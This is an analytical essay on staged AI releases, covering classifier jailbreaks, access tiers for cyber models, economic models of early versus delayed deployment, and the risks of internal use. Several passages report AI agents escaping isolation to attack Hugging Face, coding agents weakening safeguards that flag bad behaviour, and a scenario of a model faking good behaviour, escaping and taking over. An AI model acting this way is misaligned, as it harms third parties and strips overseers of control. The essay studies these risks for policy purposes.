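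Anthropic trained another classifier, which blocks that technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless coding requests. The company calls this overblocking a safety margin. If the classifiers block requests that are probably harmless as well as those that are clearly dangerous, someone who gets slightly past them is still unlikely to reach anything harmful, but legitimate users lose work when their requests are blocked.

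The episode also convinced Anthropic that the industry needs a common scale for jailbreaks. It proposes rating each jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. The Amazon bypass would score low on at least the first measure. With an agreed scale, the company and the government could have used the same criteria to decide how urgently to respond.

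The August change restricted what users receive. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the greatest risk comes from direct access, because a malicious user can keep steering the model towards harm. Someone who can only submit their own code and get back a list of flaws and suggested patches has much less opportunity to steer the model. The list could still help an attacker who submits someone else's code, so the company has to check that customers own the code they scan.

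Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes tiers, introduced in October, that match access to the work people do. Individual researchers can apply for the lowest tier, which covers work such as analysing malicious software. The second tier covers authorised test attacks and is open only to organisations, with up to 75 users each. The third allows up to 25 users per organisation to test systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government. Participants' data is retained for monitoring, though some organisations are exempt.

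Anthropic widened access partly because of the limits of a small programme. In June it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, but Glasswing had reached about 200 organisations. Anthropic also expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. Holding Mythos back for longer would have reduced misuse of Mythos itself, but defenders still waiting for access would have lost their head start.

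The tiers cover new models as they appear, including Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, so approved users can move to a more capable model without a new decision about each of them. On a test in which models rediscover known software flaws, Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6%, compared with 78.3% for Mythos 5.1. Carrying approvals over is convenient, but a clean record with the old version is weaker evidence about what the same users could do with the new one.

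### Does deployment make AI safer?

OpenAI's argument for releasing models step by step depends on how it expects AI to progress. In its 2025 statement on safety, OpenAI says it once expected a sudden jump to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental work. If progress comes in a jump, working with today's systems is little preparation for handling the dangerous one, so the best a company can do is treat today's systems with exaggerated caution. OpenAI says it took this approach with GPT-2.

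OpenAI now expects a series of gradually more useful AI systems. If so, each one helps developers prepare for the next, and society has time to adapt, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". If a model's risks became unacceptable, however, OpenAI might limit access to trusted users or release only the model's outputs. Anthropic's code-scanning product is close to the second option.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected to this account of GPT-2. He had helped plan that release and was later first author of the company's report on GPT-3. According to Nolan, he argued that GPT-2 was an early example of iterative deployment, because OpenAI released it in steps and shared what it learned at each one. He said none of the caution depended on expecting a sudden jump. He worried more that OpenAI was shifting the burden of proof, so that it would keep releasing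 models unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

Brundage is more convincing about GPT-2, because four releases over nine months fit his description well. Little harm followed, but that doesn't settle whether the caution was a mistake. Suppose OpenAI had seen a 2% chance of serious misuse that the delay could prevent, and that this misuse would have done 100 times as much harm as the delay. The expected harm from misuse would have been twice the harm from waiting, so waiting was the right choice, even though it would have looked unnecessary 98% of the time. The commentator thezvi makes a similar point about hindsight in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, and adds that iterative deployment is valuable only if a company also uses it to work out when to stop.

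Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative raised a different problem with OpenAI's argument. He told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases often and changes little each time, but that some of OpenAI's new systems might differ greatly from earlier ones. The persistent model of 2026 later confirmed his concern. Earlier models had seemed safe inside their sandboxes partly because they gave up easily, so their record was a poor guide to how a more persistent model would behave.

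The same incident supports part of OpenAI's case, since its tests had missed the failures and real use revealed them. However, restricting access to a monitored group of employees limited the damage. A company that relied on lessons from earlier models and released the new one to everybody would have discovered the same failures on a much larger scale. Expanding access gradually is therefore more important when a new model differs greatly from earlier ones.

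Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Nolan that gradual rollouts can still expose the public to harmful abilities before anyone has dealt with them. He called OpenAI's approach reckless experimentation. His objection is strongest for broad releases like the GPT-4o update and weaker for a trial among employees, although even that trial reached a public website.

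Releasing a model to a small group first may be unnecessary if the developer's tests reliably reveal dangerous abilities, its safeguards withstand attack and it monitors use well, especially when the model is only slightly better than what people already have. But these protections have sometimes failed. OpenAI's tests missed important failures in 2026, and researchers found a way past Fable's safeguards within days. Mythos was also a large advance in hacking ability, and a small first stage is most useful for advances of that size.

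Finally, a release can have effects that don't appear in incident counts. Thezvi argues that ChatGPT's most important effect was to set off a surge of use, interest and spending on language models, which also helped turn OpenAI into a product company. A model might harm none of its users and still push competitors to move faster and test less, and a company will overlook this if it judges its releases only by what happens to its own customers.

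### Did deployment make the models more capable?

The companies disclose even less about how much deployment data improved their models' abilities. Cursor published the change in acceptance rates when it retrained its code editor on users' reactions, but none of the limited releases discussed here came with a comparable figure.

GPT-2 could have produced little such data, because people ran the published weights on their own computers. With GPT-3, OpenAI filtered its models' training data using content-detection software it had developed. It also reported that developers overwhelmingly preferred InstructGPT, a version trained to follow instructions, but it did not estimate how much of the improvement came from watching customers use GPT-3. In 2026, after problems in internal use, it trained its persistent model to remember instructions better. That probably made the model more useful as well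 as safer, but OpenAI published no measurements of either effect.

Anthropic has partly separated customer use from model training. When it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it began keeping business customers' data for 30 days and promised not to train new Claude models on it or use it for any purpose besides safety. The data still drives a flywheel for the safeguards. Wider use reveals more attacks and more harmless requests blocked by mistake, which the company can use to improve its classifiers, and better classifiers make still wider use possible.

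Glasswing improved Anthropic's product without retraining the model. The company and its partners wrote reusable instructions for Mythos, which Anthropic now offers to other security teams along with software that divides a large program among several copies of Claude and sorts the results. Tools like these can help a model find more flaws, but Anthropic hasn't said how much they help, so outsiders can't tell how much of the project's success comes from the model and how much from what people learned by using it.

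## When is it better to deploy early, test on a few or wait?

Nobody can observe what would have happened if Waymo had started later or if OpenAI had published all of GPT-2 at once. Researchers therefore use models to compare deploying early, testing on a few people and waiting. Their answers differ mainly because they make different assumptions about how people find out that a technology is harmful.

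### RAND's case for imperfect cars

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) summarises *The Enemy of Good*, a report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves on when people should be able to buy driverless cars. One policy allows sales once the cars are 10% safer than the average human driver. The stricter policies require them to be 75% or 90% safer, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

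*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes the model behind the comparison. The user sets how safe driverless cars are at first, how quickly they improve and spread, and how much people drive. The model then estimates road deaths each year with and without driverless cars. It does not predict any of these inputs.

RAND's main example compares an early introduction with a late one:

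| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% better than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| Later improvement | About 90% better by 2035 | None needed |
| Time to reach 80% of all miles driven | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Early introduction saved more lives in the near term in most of the 500 scenarios examined, and in the long term in all of them.

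A rough calculation helps explain the gap. Suppose human drivers would cause 37,000 deaths a year, about the American total for 2016, and adoption and safety both rise linearly. Early introduction then saves about 780,000 lives by 2070 and late introduction about 400,000, which is close to RAND's ratio. If the early cars instead stay only 10% safer than human drivers until 2040, when everyone gets the better version, early introduction still saves about 680,000 lives. So about three-quarters of the gap comes from starting to replace human drivers 20 years earlier, and the rest from faster improvement.

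RAND argues that widespread use would help the cars improve faster, and Waymo's record is weak evidence for that. But in this example, introducing the cars early is better even if developers learn nothing from their use for 20 years, which makes RAND's conclusion stronger than it first appears.

### What if nobody knows how safe the cars are?

The assumption that somebody can tell when a car is 10% safer than a human driver is harder to accept. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, showing a 10% improvement in the death rate takes roughly 50 billion miles of driving, which would take their test fleet of 100 cars more than 2,000 years. RAND acknowledges that there is no accepted way to measure this before widespread use. Russ Martin of the Governors Highway Safety Association called the analysis "deeply speculative", partly for this reason, according to Medical Xpress (2017).

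The choice of human drivers for the comparison could also create or erase a 10% advantage. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* points out that comparing a new robotaxi on good roads with a human average that includes drunk drivers and 20-year-old cars is unfair. *Safety Is Not Their First Priority* accepts that it would be hard to justify holding back a car 100 times as safe as a human driver, but objects to using the same argument for cars only about as safe as people, especially if the remaining danger falls on vulnerable groups.

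Widespread use would quickly show how safe driverless cars are, but it could cause more deaths. If driverless cars covered 1% of American miles, they would drive about 34 billion miles a year, enough to measure their death rate to within 20% in about three months. If they turned out to be twice as dangerous as human drivers, they would kill about 90 more people in those three months than human drivers would have over the same miles. Measuring the injury rate takes only 125 million miles, so a much smaller fleet could do it. RAND's example leaves out the option of starting with such a fleet and expanding it if the injury rate is low.

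A public backlash is the largest threat to RAND's result. Kalra warned that one crash could halt the whole industry, and concluded that the right time to start is "probably somewhere in between" the two policies. On RAND's figures, early introduction saves more lives on average unless it has more than a 47% chance of ending driverless cars for good. The late start leads to 520,000 more deaths over 20 years, or about 26,000 for each year of delay. A one-year wait would still save lives on average if it reduced the chance of a permanent backlash by more than about 2.4 percentage points.

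Good safety statistics may not prevent a public backlash. Koopman argues in *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles* that people will judge each crash by whether they think they would have avoided it themselves. Noema's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* reports that strong safety data has not made people trust driverless cars more. However, the public can turn against one company without stopping the others, as when Cruise's 2023 crash ended its robotaxi business but not Waymo's.

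### When time reveals the danger

RAND assumes that the cars already drive slightly better than people. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, models a technology that might turn out to be disastrous. In the model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology is dangerous, a disaster eventually reveals this, and some sectors cannot switch back.

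Each year without a disaster is good news:

odds of danger after t years = starting odds × e^(−λt),

where λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would arrive if the technology were dangerous. A sector should switch when

yearly gain from switching > μ × λ × η × loss from being stuck.

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is dangerous, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back after a disaster. As μ falls and the new technology's advantage over the old one grows, more sectors meet the condition for switching. The least dangerous sectors should switch first.

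In an example from the paper's earlier draft (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023), a new technology has a 20% chance of being dangerous. If it is, a disaster would arrive after 20 years on average, and half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to switch back to the old one. The damage in each sector would be one to five times its output. The old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%. Under these assumptions, it is best to take about 40 years to reach full adoption. By the draft's formula, about 3% of sectors should have switched after 20 years, and 29% after 30.

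If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Counterintuitively, a better technology justifies a longer wait in this model, because greater capability also makes the disaster worse. When growth is fast, most of the benefits also lie far in the future, so a short delay reduces them only slightly.

Private companies would switch too early because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman find that a temporary ban in the most dangerous sectors can be better than letting companies choose.

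Two of the assumptions favour waiting. In the numerical example, the new technology starts no better than the old one, so society loses almost nothing by delaying in the early years. More importantly, the rate at which the disaster arrives doesn't depend on how many sectors use the technology, so society learns just as much without using it. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this as a simplification, since people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. In the draft they also accept that early adoption might speed up learning or add to the risk.

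### When only use reveals the harm

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, changes this assumption. In the model of Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, people discover a harm only by using the technology. The model has two periods and four quantities:

- **b** is the benefit in each period if everyone uses the technology.
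- **d** is the damage in each period if the technology is harmful. It is larger than b, so nobody would want to keep using a technology they knew to be harmful.
- **μ** is the probability, at the start, that the technology is harmful.
- **δ**, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight given to the second period relative to the first.

Suppose that everyone adopts the technology at once and can give it up later. Full use reveals any harm by the end of the first period, so the expected value of early adoption is

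b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b.

The first period brings the benefit b minus the expected damage μd. In the second period, people keep the technology only if it has proved safe, which has a probability of 1 − μ. Early adoption is worthwhile as long as the total is positive, or

μ < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb).

With b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9, the limit is 1.9/4.9, or about 0.39. If use taught people nothing, they should adopt the technology only when b is greater than μd, which gives a limit of 0.25. Suppose that the chance of harm is 30%. Society then expects to lose 0.2 in the first period, but the option to continue with a safe technology is worth 0.63, so early adoption has an expected value of 0.43. (The 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, which would put the limit at 0.61. But the value is already −0.55 when μ = 0.5, so the sign should be a plus.)

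The limit would be higher if the benefits lasted longer. If a safe technology yields b in every later period instead of only one, the future is worth up to 9b rather than 0.9b, and early adoption is worthwhile up to μ ≈ 0.77. This is the best argument for accepting some early harm, since a short period of learning can secure benefits for decades.

The result also depends on noticing the harm and stopping promptly. If full use has only a 50% chance of revealing the harm in the first period, the value of early adoption at μ = 0.3 falls from 0.43 to 0.025. Some harms from AI are hard to notice, such as when users believe a chatbot's false claims and never find out. Deploying early to learn about such a harm makes little sense unless someone is measuring it.

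### What could a laboratory find out?

Gans calls learning without real use "lab learning". If the lab learns at the same rate whether or not people use the technology, and adoption is reversible, then learning gives no reason to speed up or delay adoption. People should use the technology if b is greater than μd and otherwise wait for the lab's results.

Combining his two cases gives an estimate that, at μ = 0.3, waiting is better than early use if the laboratory has more than about a 75% chance of finding a harm that exists. Early use is worth 0.43. Waiting is worth 0.63 if the laboratory is certain to find any harm in one period, but only 0.225 if it has a 50% chance of finding it.

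That chance varies with the type of harm. Gans notes that pre-approval already works in areas such as medicines and building codes, where a product behaves much the same in tests as in use. He is less hopeful about pre-approval for harms that depend on how people respond. For example, a social media algorithm might look harmless in a short trial but change people's behaviour after wide release. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both kinds of learning at once, as well as harms that appear only after a technology has been in use for some time.

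### What changes when there is no way back?

If people can't give up the technology once they have adopted it, learning that it is harmful still lets society stop others from adopting it, but the first users are stuck with the damage. The table shows the best share of people to start with under Gans's payoffs, using the same values of b, d and δ.

| Chance that the technology is harmful | Use teaches nothing | Use reveals harm, reversible | Use reveals harm, irreversible |
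|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Everyone | Everyone | Everyone |
| 20% | Everyone | Everyone | 69% |
| 28% | Nobody | Everyone | 42% |
| 35% | Nobody | Everyone | Nobody |
| 45% | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

When adoption is irreversible, the chance to learn makes an optimist more cautious and a pessimist bolder. At a 20% chance of harm, the technology looks good enough for everyone, but it is better to hold back 31% of people in case the others discover a problem. At 28% it looks too dangerous to use at all, but what the first 42% discover justifies the risk to them. Full adoption is best only up to about 15%, compared with 39% in the reversible case. (The draft's formula allows partial adoption up to 33%, but by its own payoffs never adopting is better above about 29%.)

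These shares are much larger than a typical trial because the chance of discovering a harm rises in proportion to use. In the reversible case at μ = 0.3, starting with everyone is worth 0.43, starting with half of the population is worth 0.125, and starting with a tenth loses 0.02. Starting with a tenth loses because one period without trouble would not be enough evidence of safety to justify expanding.

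In practice, Gans recommends small-scale experiments rather than such large trials. His essay *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024) proposes them as a way to find harms while people can still limit the damage. This advice makes sense if a small experiment reveals more than in proportion to its size, which his formal model doesn't allow.

### How fast should use grow?

Even a technology that deserves wide use can spread too fast. Suppose a harm takes a year to become visible. A company that doubles its users every month will have about 4,000 times as many users by then, while one that doubles them every year will have twice as many.

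Koh and Sanguanmoo extend their adaptive sandbox to this problem with an adaptive speed limit. The regulator caps how much a company can expand in each period and adjusts the cap as it learns from use and from the passage of time. They prove that the speed limit, like the sandbox, gives the best worst-case result and leaves the regulator no reason to abandon it. If the number of possible levels of use is finite, no other rule in their model does both. They do not estimate the right speed for any real technology.

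Going slowly also gives people time to prepare laws and safety measures, and Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their result still holds when the harm can become easier to manage over time. But the knowledge gained during a pause may not last. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models safety research that loses some of its value as AI becomes more capable. If half the knowledge survives each unit of progress, only an eighth is left after three units. Pausing early protects more of the later development, while pausing later lets researchers use better tools and study models closer to the ones that worry them. In the paper's model, an early pause is best if research is equally productive at every stage and all its results carry over to later models.

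### How many people should take part in a test?

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, ask how large a test should be when a small group can reveal more than its share. In their model, a test on n people has a chance of

(n/κ)^α

of producing useful information. Here κ is the number of people needed to be certain of an answer, and α is a number below 1. The lower α is, the more a small test reveals.

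If κ is one million and α is 0.5, a test on 10,000 people has a 10% chance of producing an answer, and a test on 250,000 has a 50% chance. Doubling the chance takes four times as many people, so the first participants add the most to it.

Now suppose that each participant causes an expected net harm of $1 to society, and that knowing the answer would be worth 5 cents for each of 10 million people, or $500,000 in total. The expected value of the test is

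$500,000 × √(n/1,000,000) − $1 × n.

The test's expected net gain is highest at n = 62,500. The test then costs $62,500 and has a one in four chance of producing information worth $500,000, so its net gain is $62,500 on average. Releasing the product to everyone at once would cause an expected net harm of $10 million in the same period.

Developers would choose a larger test because they ignore much of the harm to other people and are more optimistic about the product. A developer that values the information three times as highly relative to the cost will want 562,500 participants, or nine times as many.

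The value of α depends on the type of failure. With α at 0.1, a test on 10,000 people would have a 63% chance of producing an answer, but with α at 0.9 it would have less than a 2% chance. Small tests reveal common problems, such as a confusing instruction, but usually miss rare ones. If an agent fails once in a million tasks, 10,000 tasks have about a 1% chance of exposing the problem, and 20,000 about 2%. The chance of finding a rare failure rises almost in proportion to use, as in Gans's model, so a small test is a poor way to learn about it.

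The choice of participants also matters, but the formula omits it. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing as the kind of limited release their model predicts, but the project's hand-picked defenders could reveal little about what criminals would do.

A limited release can help the people who get it, even if the developer learns nothing from it. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a contest between attackers and defenders and compares a public release with one that leaves attackers a generation behind. If both sides always have the newest model, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 with GPT-4o to 0.34 with Claude Mythos Preview, while defenders end up only slightly better off. Giving defenders the new model first is the best strategy across the range of costs examined in the study.

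### Why not make developers pay for the harm?

Economists often recommend taxing an activity by the amount of harm it does to others, so that a company can make its own decisions while taking that harm into account. Guerreiro and colleagues show why such a tax can fail for AI.

Suppose a product would earn its developer $10 million, and the regulator sees a 20% chance of it doing $100 million of harm to the public. The expected harm is $20 million, so the regulator would want to keep the product off the market. If the developer has to pay for any harm but thinks the chance is only 5%, it expects to pay $5 million, so it releases the product.

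Limited liability makes this worse. If the developer can never pay more than the $10 million it earns, it expects to pay only $2 million, even if it agrees with the regulator.

The regulator could instead charge the expected $20 million in advance. This would stop the release, but an advance tax is much less suited to setting the size of a test. The number of people a developer wants to test on depends on what it expects to learn, so the right tax depends on the developer's beliefs. An optimistic developer should pay more, which gives every developer a reason to pretend to be worried. If the regulator sets a single rate, some developers will test on too many people and others on too few.

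Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage rule. The regulator first compares the expected benefit of a full release with the expected harm to everyone. If the benefit is larger, the developer can release the product immediately. Otherwise, the developer can only test it on a limited number of people, up to a set maximum. After the test, the regulator repeats the comparison with the new information and either allows a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the product.

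The regulator does not need to know what the developer believes, because the limit is the same for all developers. In the model, developers are at least as optimistic as the regulator, so they all test the product on as many people as the limit allows. The result is the same as if the regulator made every decision itself. Real sandboxes and permits have a similar structure, though they rarely set the number of users by calculation.

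If the test produces no information, the product is no more attractive than before and the regulator orders its withdrawal. This has a 75% chance of happening in the example with 62,500 participants. Gans's model treats a period without trouble as good news, whereas this model requires the test to produce positive evidence. That requirement is safer when a test might have found no trouble because it was a poor test, but it can remove a good product. A real regulator could reduce that risk by allowing a second test, which a two-period model leaves out.

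The rule also relies heavily on the regulator's judgement. Guerreiro and colleagues measure success by the regulator's own beliefs about the risk, so a regulator that is too pessimistic would block useful products and still appear successful by that measure. The regulator would also have to estimate α and κ before the test, when it knows least about the product.

If a release cannot be reversed, testing has no role in their model. The regulator should allow products whose expected benefits exceed their expected harms and forbid the rest. This rule is stricter than Gans's because their model treats the first release as final, while in his model society can still protect people who have not yet adopted the technology. Gans's model is the better guide when a developer can stop adding users but cannot undo the effects on those it already has. Their model fits published weights better, because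 anyone who has a copy can pass it on.

### Firms that pilot early and commit late

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models this choice for a company that buys AI. The company can install a system now, run a pilot or wait for better AI. Installing a system costs a fixed amount that the company can't recover. The system starts earning at once but benefits from only part of the later progress in AI. A pilot earns nothing, but the company learns how to prepare its data, train its staff and check the results. It can then install a better system later or drop the idea.

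Tewari calculates the value of each option for an imaginary company. In every row of the table, today's AI has a quality of 1, and a pilot costs 0.12.

| Expected quality of future AI | Share of the improvement an early system captures | Install now | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 80% | **0.054** | −0.103 | 0.000 |
| 1.8 | 20% | −0.098 | **0.117** | 0.014 |
| 1.8 | 80% | **0.358** | 0.117 | 0.014 |
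| 2.4 | 20% | 0.016 | **0.726** | 0.160 |
| 2.4 | 90% | **0.947** | 0.726 | 0.160 |

When an early system captures only 20% of later improvements in AI, faster progress strengthens the case for a pilot over installing now. The company doesn't want to pay for a system that would gain little from the much better AI it expects soon. If the system is easy to upgrade, the company can install it now and still benefit from later progress.

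In the second row, the pilot would be better than waiting if its cost were below about 0.22, which is how much its lessons add to the value of the later decision. A pilot that teaches nothing useful about the next system adds almost nothing, even if it produces an impressive demonstration. Tewari advises companies to decide beforehand which result would lead them to install the system and which would make them stop.

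The numbers are only illustrations, and Tewari works for a firm that invests in AI companies. More importantly, the model counts only the company's profit. A bank could learn from a pilot how to use an AI agent efficiently without learning anything about how the agent affects people whose loan applications it rejects. The bank would then have a good commercial reason to expand its use of the agent, but no new evidence that the agent is safe. Still, the model explains why companies may choose limited trials even without regulation, especially when AI is improving quickly.

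### Which conditions favour each choice?

These models mostly lead to the same conclusions when they share the same assumptions. Deploying early is best when people can reverse the deployment, when only real use can teach them what they need to know, and when delay has serious downsides. Waiting is best when the harm would be permanent and time or laboratory work can reveal it. Testing on a few people is best when a small group can reveal the main harms and the developer can still act on the results.

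These conditions can conflict, as when a harm would be catastrophic but can't be discovered without wide use. The choice should then usually depend on the size of the worst harm. In Gans's reversible case, raising the damage d from 4 to 400 lowers the highest acceptable chance of harm from 39% to about 0.5%. Even if the benefits of a safe technology continued indefinitely, the limit would be only about 2.4%. The value of learning can justify a somewhat larger risk, but not a substantial chance of a disaster hundreds of times larger than the yearly benefit.

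| Condition | Deploy early | Test on a few | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | The developer can withdraw the system and its effects fade | The developer can stop expanding, but some effects on the first users may last | Even a small release could have permanent effects |
| Worst harm | Small for each person and in total | Serious, but limited by the size of the test | Catastrophic, even from a single failure |
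| What small tests reveal | Little, because the harm appears only in wide use | Most of the harms that matter | Little, but laboratory work or time may reveal more |
| Cost of delay | High, because people lose large benefits or suffer existing harms | Moderate, or a limited release provides the most urgent benefits | Low, or the delay allows people to make the system safer |
| Example | Suggestions in a code editor | Delivery robots in a new district | Publishing the weights of a model that could help someone cause mass deaths |

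## Is it safer to withhold a model from the public while its developer uses it?

A developer that withholds a model from the public usually keeps using it. Delaying release protects outsiders from some dangers, mainly criminal misuse, but the developer's staff can still use the model to build its successor.

How far the public falls behind the developer depends on how quickly the developer builds new models. Suppose a company releases every model four months after its staff start using it. If a new generation takes a year to build, the public is on average a third of a generation behind. If AI speeds up research so much that a new generation takes two months, the same delay leaves the public two generations behind.

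### What do AI agents do inside OpenAI?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share completed rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

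These figures don't show how much faster research has become. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, and easier tasks would raise the success rate even if the agents were no better. OpenAI's first *Research acceleration* report, from September, counts 3.1 eight-hour days of agent running time for every day of human work, but an agent may achieve much less in a day than a person does. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months needed at least one human intervention. People still set the research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

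Each model now helps to build the next. This loop resembles a data flywheel, but using the model mainly produces research work rather than data on customers' behaviour. The loop doesn't depend on customers, so withholding a model from them does little to slow it.

### Can an unreleased model harm the public?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during internal tests of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says the models were running with reduced safeguards so that the company could measure their capabilities. The agents got past the controls meant to isolate them, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

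California sued OpenAI in November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. According to the complaint, OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face contacted it. The state also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on the allegations, but OpenAI's own account is enough to show that an unreleased model can harm people who have never used it. Models inside a company may even be more dangerous than the versions customers get, because developers sometimes remove the safeguards for tests.

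### The argument against delaying release alone

*Beware delaying public deployment* is an essay from around the end of June 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. It tentatively recommends that companies not delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use. Its main concern is that an AI could take over the world, either in pursuit of goals that no human shares or on behalf of one person or a small group.

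The argument starts with a company whose staff use a model to automate AI research, and the model builds a more capable successor. The essay argues that the first model's goals determine the successor's, so a model with bad goals that fully automates research is already in a very strong position. *AI 2027* illustrates this with Agent-4, a model that automates research in late 2027 and builds Agent-5. By December, company and government leaders defer to Agent-5, whose goals differ from theirs. In the scenario, humanity dies in 2030, long after the last good chance to intervene.

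Testing the successor before release would then come too late. It might be able to fake good behaviour, outmanoeuvre the people who want to hold it back, or escape. Someone might steal it. It would also be extremely useful, so a company or government in a race would face heavy pressure to release it.

If the public has only much older models than the developer uses, people outside the company are less likely to understand what is coming or respond in time, and a few people control the strongest AI. Public release also gives outside safety researchers better models to study and lets people use AI to reason and coordinate. In *AI 2027*, only the leading company and a few senior officials see the rapid progress, which is one reason nobody acts effectively.

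The first part of the argument supports checks before internal use, but it does not show that delaying release is harmful, because a company could test its models earlier and still release them late. The case against delay therefore depends on whether outsiders would use their access to understand the danger and act on it. The essay gives a plausible account of how they would, but no measurements.

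Some evidence supports the concern about internal use. In October, OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour, according to EconoTimes. This shows that agents can damage the checks that later models depend on, though it falls far short of an AI passing on its goals.

Releasing a model also doesn't guarantee that outsiders will keep up with the developer's staff, even when both have the same tools. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that nearly everyone inside OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, while use elsewhere was lower and more uneven. In June 2026 the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as much AI output as in November 2025.

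### Misuse, defenders and rivals

Delay is most clearly useful when a model could help someone cause mass deaths. An attacker with a new disease only has to succeed once, and a population may need months or years to protect itself. *Beware delaying public deployment* concedes that holding back the first models that pose a real risk of catastrophic misuse would probably reduce the danger in the short term. It also accepts that attackers are likely to have a greater advantage in biology than in hacking.

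A model can refuse dangerous biology requests without hindering defenders much. Refusals hinder defenders more in cybersecurity, because a program's owner and a criminal may both ask a model to find flaws in the program. Delaying the model's public release gives the owner time to repair them first. OpenAI calls the present a "defender's window", a short period in which defenders may have the advantage. That advantage depends on repairing flaws, and during Project Glasswing repairs fell far behind discoveries.

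The essay considers keeping public models permanently behind the best ones, so that defenders always have better tools than attackers. It says this might be the best strategy against misuse in the near to medium term, but the policy would be expensive and require discipline. If the public later got a much stronger model all at once, society might also be less prepared than after a series of small steps.

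It concludes that delaying public release reduces misuse risk in the near term, has unclear effects over roughly one to five years, and is probably harmful after that. The long-term conclusion assumes that the worst weapons will be new technologies invented by superintelligent AI, in which case society's general handling of AI would matter more than any specific defence. Someone who expects the main danger to come from known diseases or ordinary software flaws has much less reason to accept early release.

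Anthropic's staff began using Mythos on 24 February 2026. The essay judges that the model posed no significant risk of global catastrophe and that Anthropic should probably have released it soon after training. That is a very high bar for delay. An immediate release would have given criminals the model before Project Glasswing's partners had found any of the flaws in their systems, and a wave of attacks on hospitals would be worth preventing even if it fell short of a global catastrophe. Anthropic also said in June that its safeguards were not yet strong enough. On the evidence available, some delay was reasonable, though how long it should have lasted remains unclear.

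Releasing a model can also help rivals progress faster, which the essay calls plausibly the biggest downside of release. Competitors can use the model in their own research or train on its answers, which is called distillation. Suppose the leading company is eight months ahead and willing to use that time for safety work. If a release lets rivals catch up by four months, the company can pause for only half as long before they overtake it. But a smaller lead also makes it harder for one company to dominate everyone else, so whether it is good or bad depends heavily on whether the leader would have used the extra time to be cautious. Developers could also try to block the use of their models for advanced AI research, as Anthropic has begun to do.

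The essay also concedes that delaying release may be a politically useful first step towards slowing development, but says supporters should admit it if that is their aim. It accepts that internal use may help a company find out how a model behaves, as OpenAI's trial of its persistent model did, but favours starting with work where mistakes matter less than in AI research. For models that can almost automate that research, it favours reversing the usual order, so that companies release them to the public before using them to build successors.

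These positions can be combined. A company could first let a few employees use a new model for office work under close monitoring, then release it with safeguards, and only then use it to help develop its successor. This order would keep the first stage small and prevent the company from getting far ahead in secret. But the company would give up months of faster research, so few companies are likely to choose this order unless their rivals do too.

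### Can selected outsiders stand in for the public?

A company can also give a withheld model to chosen safety researchers, officials and defenders. The essay thinks this misses most of the benefits of public release, because only wide use shows what a model can really do and makes society aware of it. How much is lost depends on the benefit:

| Benefit of public release | What access for selected outsiders keeps |
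|---|---|
| Defenders can repair weaknesses | Most of it for those chosen, but little for everyone else |
| Experts can study the model's behaviour | Much of it, if they have enough access and can publish what they find |
| Varied use reveals unexpected abilities and failures | A small part, since a few hundred organisations will try fewer things than millions of people |
| Voters and legislators see what AI can do | Little, unless the chosen outsiders can demonstrate it |
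| Power is less concentrated | Little, because the developer decides who gets access |

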